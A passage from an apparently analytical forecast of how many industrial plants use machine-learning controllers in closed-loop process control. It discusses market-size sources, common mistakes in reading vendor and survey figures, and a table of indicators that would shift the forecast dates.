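| Gartner, 2025 | No, "key use cases" | No | Not stated | No | 0 |

ARC scores best because it estimated sales and compared them with a wider market, but market sizes from different sources aren't always comparable. Buenemann puts AI optimization at 10% of the overall market for advanced control and optimization, which implies a total of about $600 million. KBV Research's *Global Advanced Process Control Market* (2019) forecast $24.2 billion by 2025, 40 times as much, for a market with nearly the same name but with hardware included. Dividing Buenemann's figure for AI sales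 by KBV's total would give a share of 0.25% instead of 10%.

### Three ways to get the wrong answer

Vendors' counts don't measure the share of plants that use machine learning in closed-loop control. Imubit reports that seven of the top ten American refiners trust its products, but this doesn't imply 70% adoption, because each company can own many refineries with many units each. Some of the case studies on the same page also describe models that only guide operators' decisions. A hundred controllers, each at a different plant, would cover 1% of 10,000 plants.

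Sales are also easy to confuse with installed base. ARC's figure of 10% of the market in 2024 and a share of 1% of plants in 2026 can both be right, because the first measures sales and the second measures installed base. If plants replace 5% of their optimization systems each year and 10% of the replacements are learned systems, the learned share of the installed base rises by only half a percentage point a year.

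The third mistake is to assume that adoption will follow one smooth curve. In Deloitte's survey, 18% of manufacturers report using "Physical AI / closed-loop systems", but that category combines robots with controllers, and the survey covers manufacturers in general. If the central curve starts at 18%, learned control reaches 50% in 2035, 18 years earlier than with a 1% start. The curve also doesn't allow for growth flattening early, as it did for fly-by-wire.

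### What should change the forecast

The thresholds below are judgements, set so that an ordinary year's news would not cross them.

| Indicator | Move the dates earlier if | Move them later if |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controllers' share of new optimization systems sold | Above 25% by 2030 | Still 10% or less in 2030 |
| Random survey of 1,000 or more plants | 3% or more have one running | 0.3% or fewer do |
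| One vendor's count, same definition each time | Imubit passes 200 by the end of 2028 | Below 140 at the end of 2030 |
| Controllers still running three years after start-up | More than 80% | Fewer than half |
| Plants whose own staff install and maintain one | Ten plants, for a year each | None by 2030 |
| Insurers' terms | Two large industrial insurers lower premiums for plants with guarded learned controllers | Two exclude losses that learned controllers cause |
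| Protection systems | A certifier approves a learned function that can shut down a process | A regulator bans such functions |

If learned controllers take 25% of new sales and plants replace 5% of their systems a year, the installed share rises by 1.25 points a year. At that rate, the share would go from 1% to 10% in about seven years without further growth in sales, which justifies switching to the 13-year case. Counting from 100 controllers at the end of 2026, Imubit's thresholds correspond to doubling times of two and eight years.

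The survey is the most valuable item on the list, and it has to be large. If 1% of plants qualify, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. A sample of 100 would most likely include one qualifying plant or none.

Insurers and certifiers are worth watching because they lose money or reputation when a controller fails, so their decisions are harder to dismiss as marketing. A first certificate should set the start date of the forecast for protection systems but leave the setpoint forecast unchanged. An exclusion clause would affect setpoint optimization directly, and a forecaster who saw two should switch to the 30-year case and cut the ceiling to 30%. The forecast would then reach 10% in about 2045, or 2046 with the delay for trust, and would never reach 50%.
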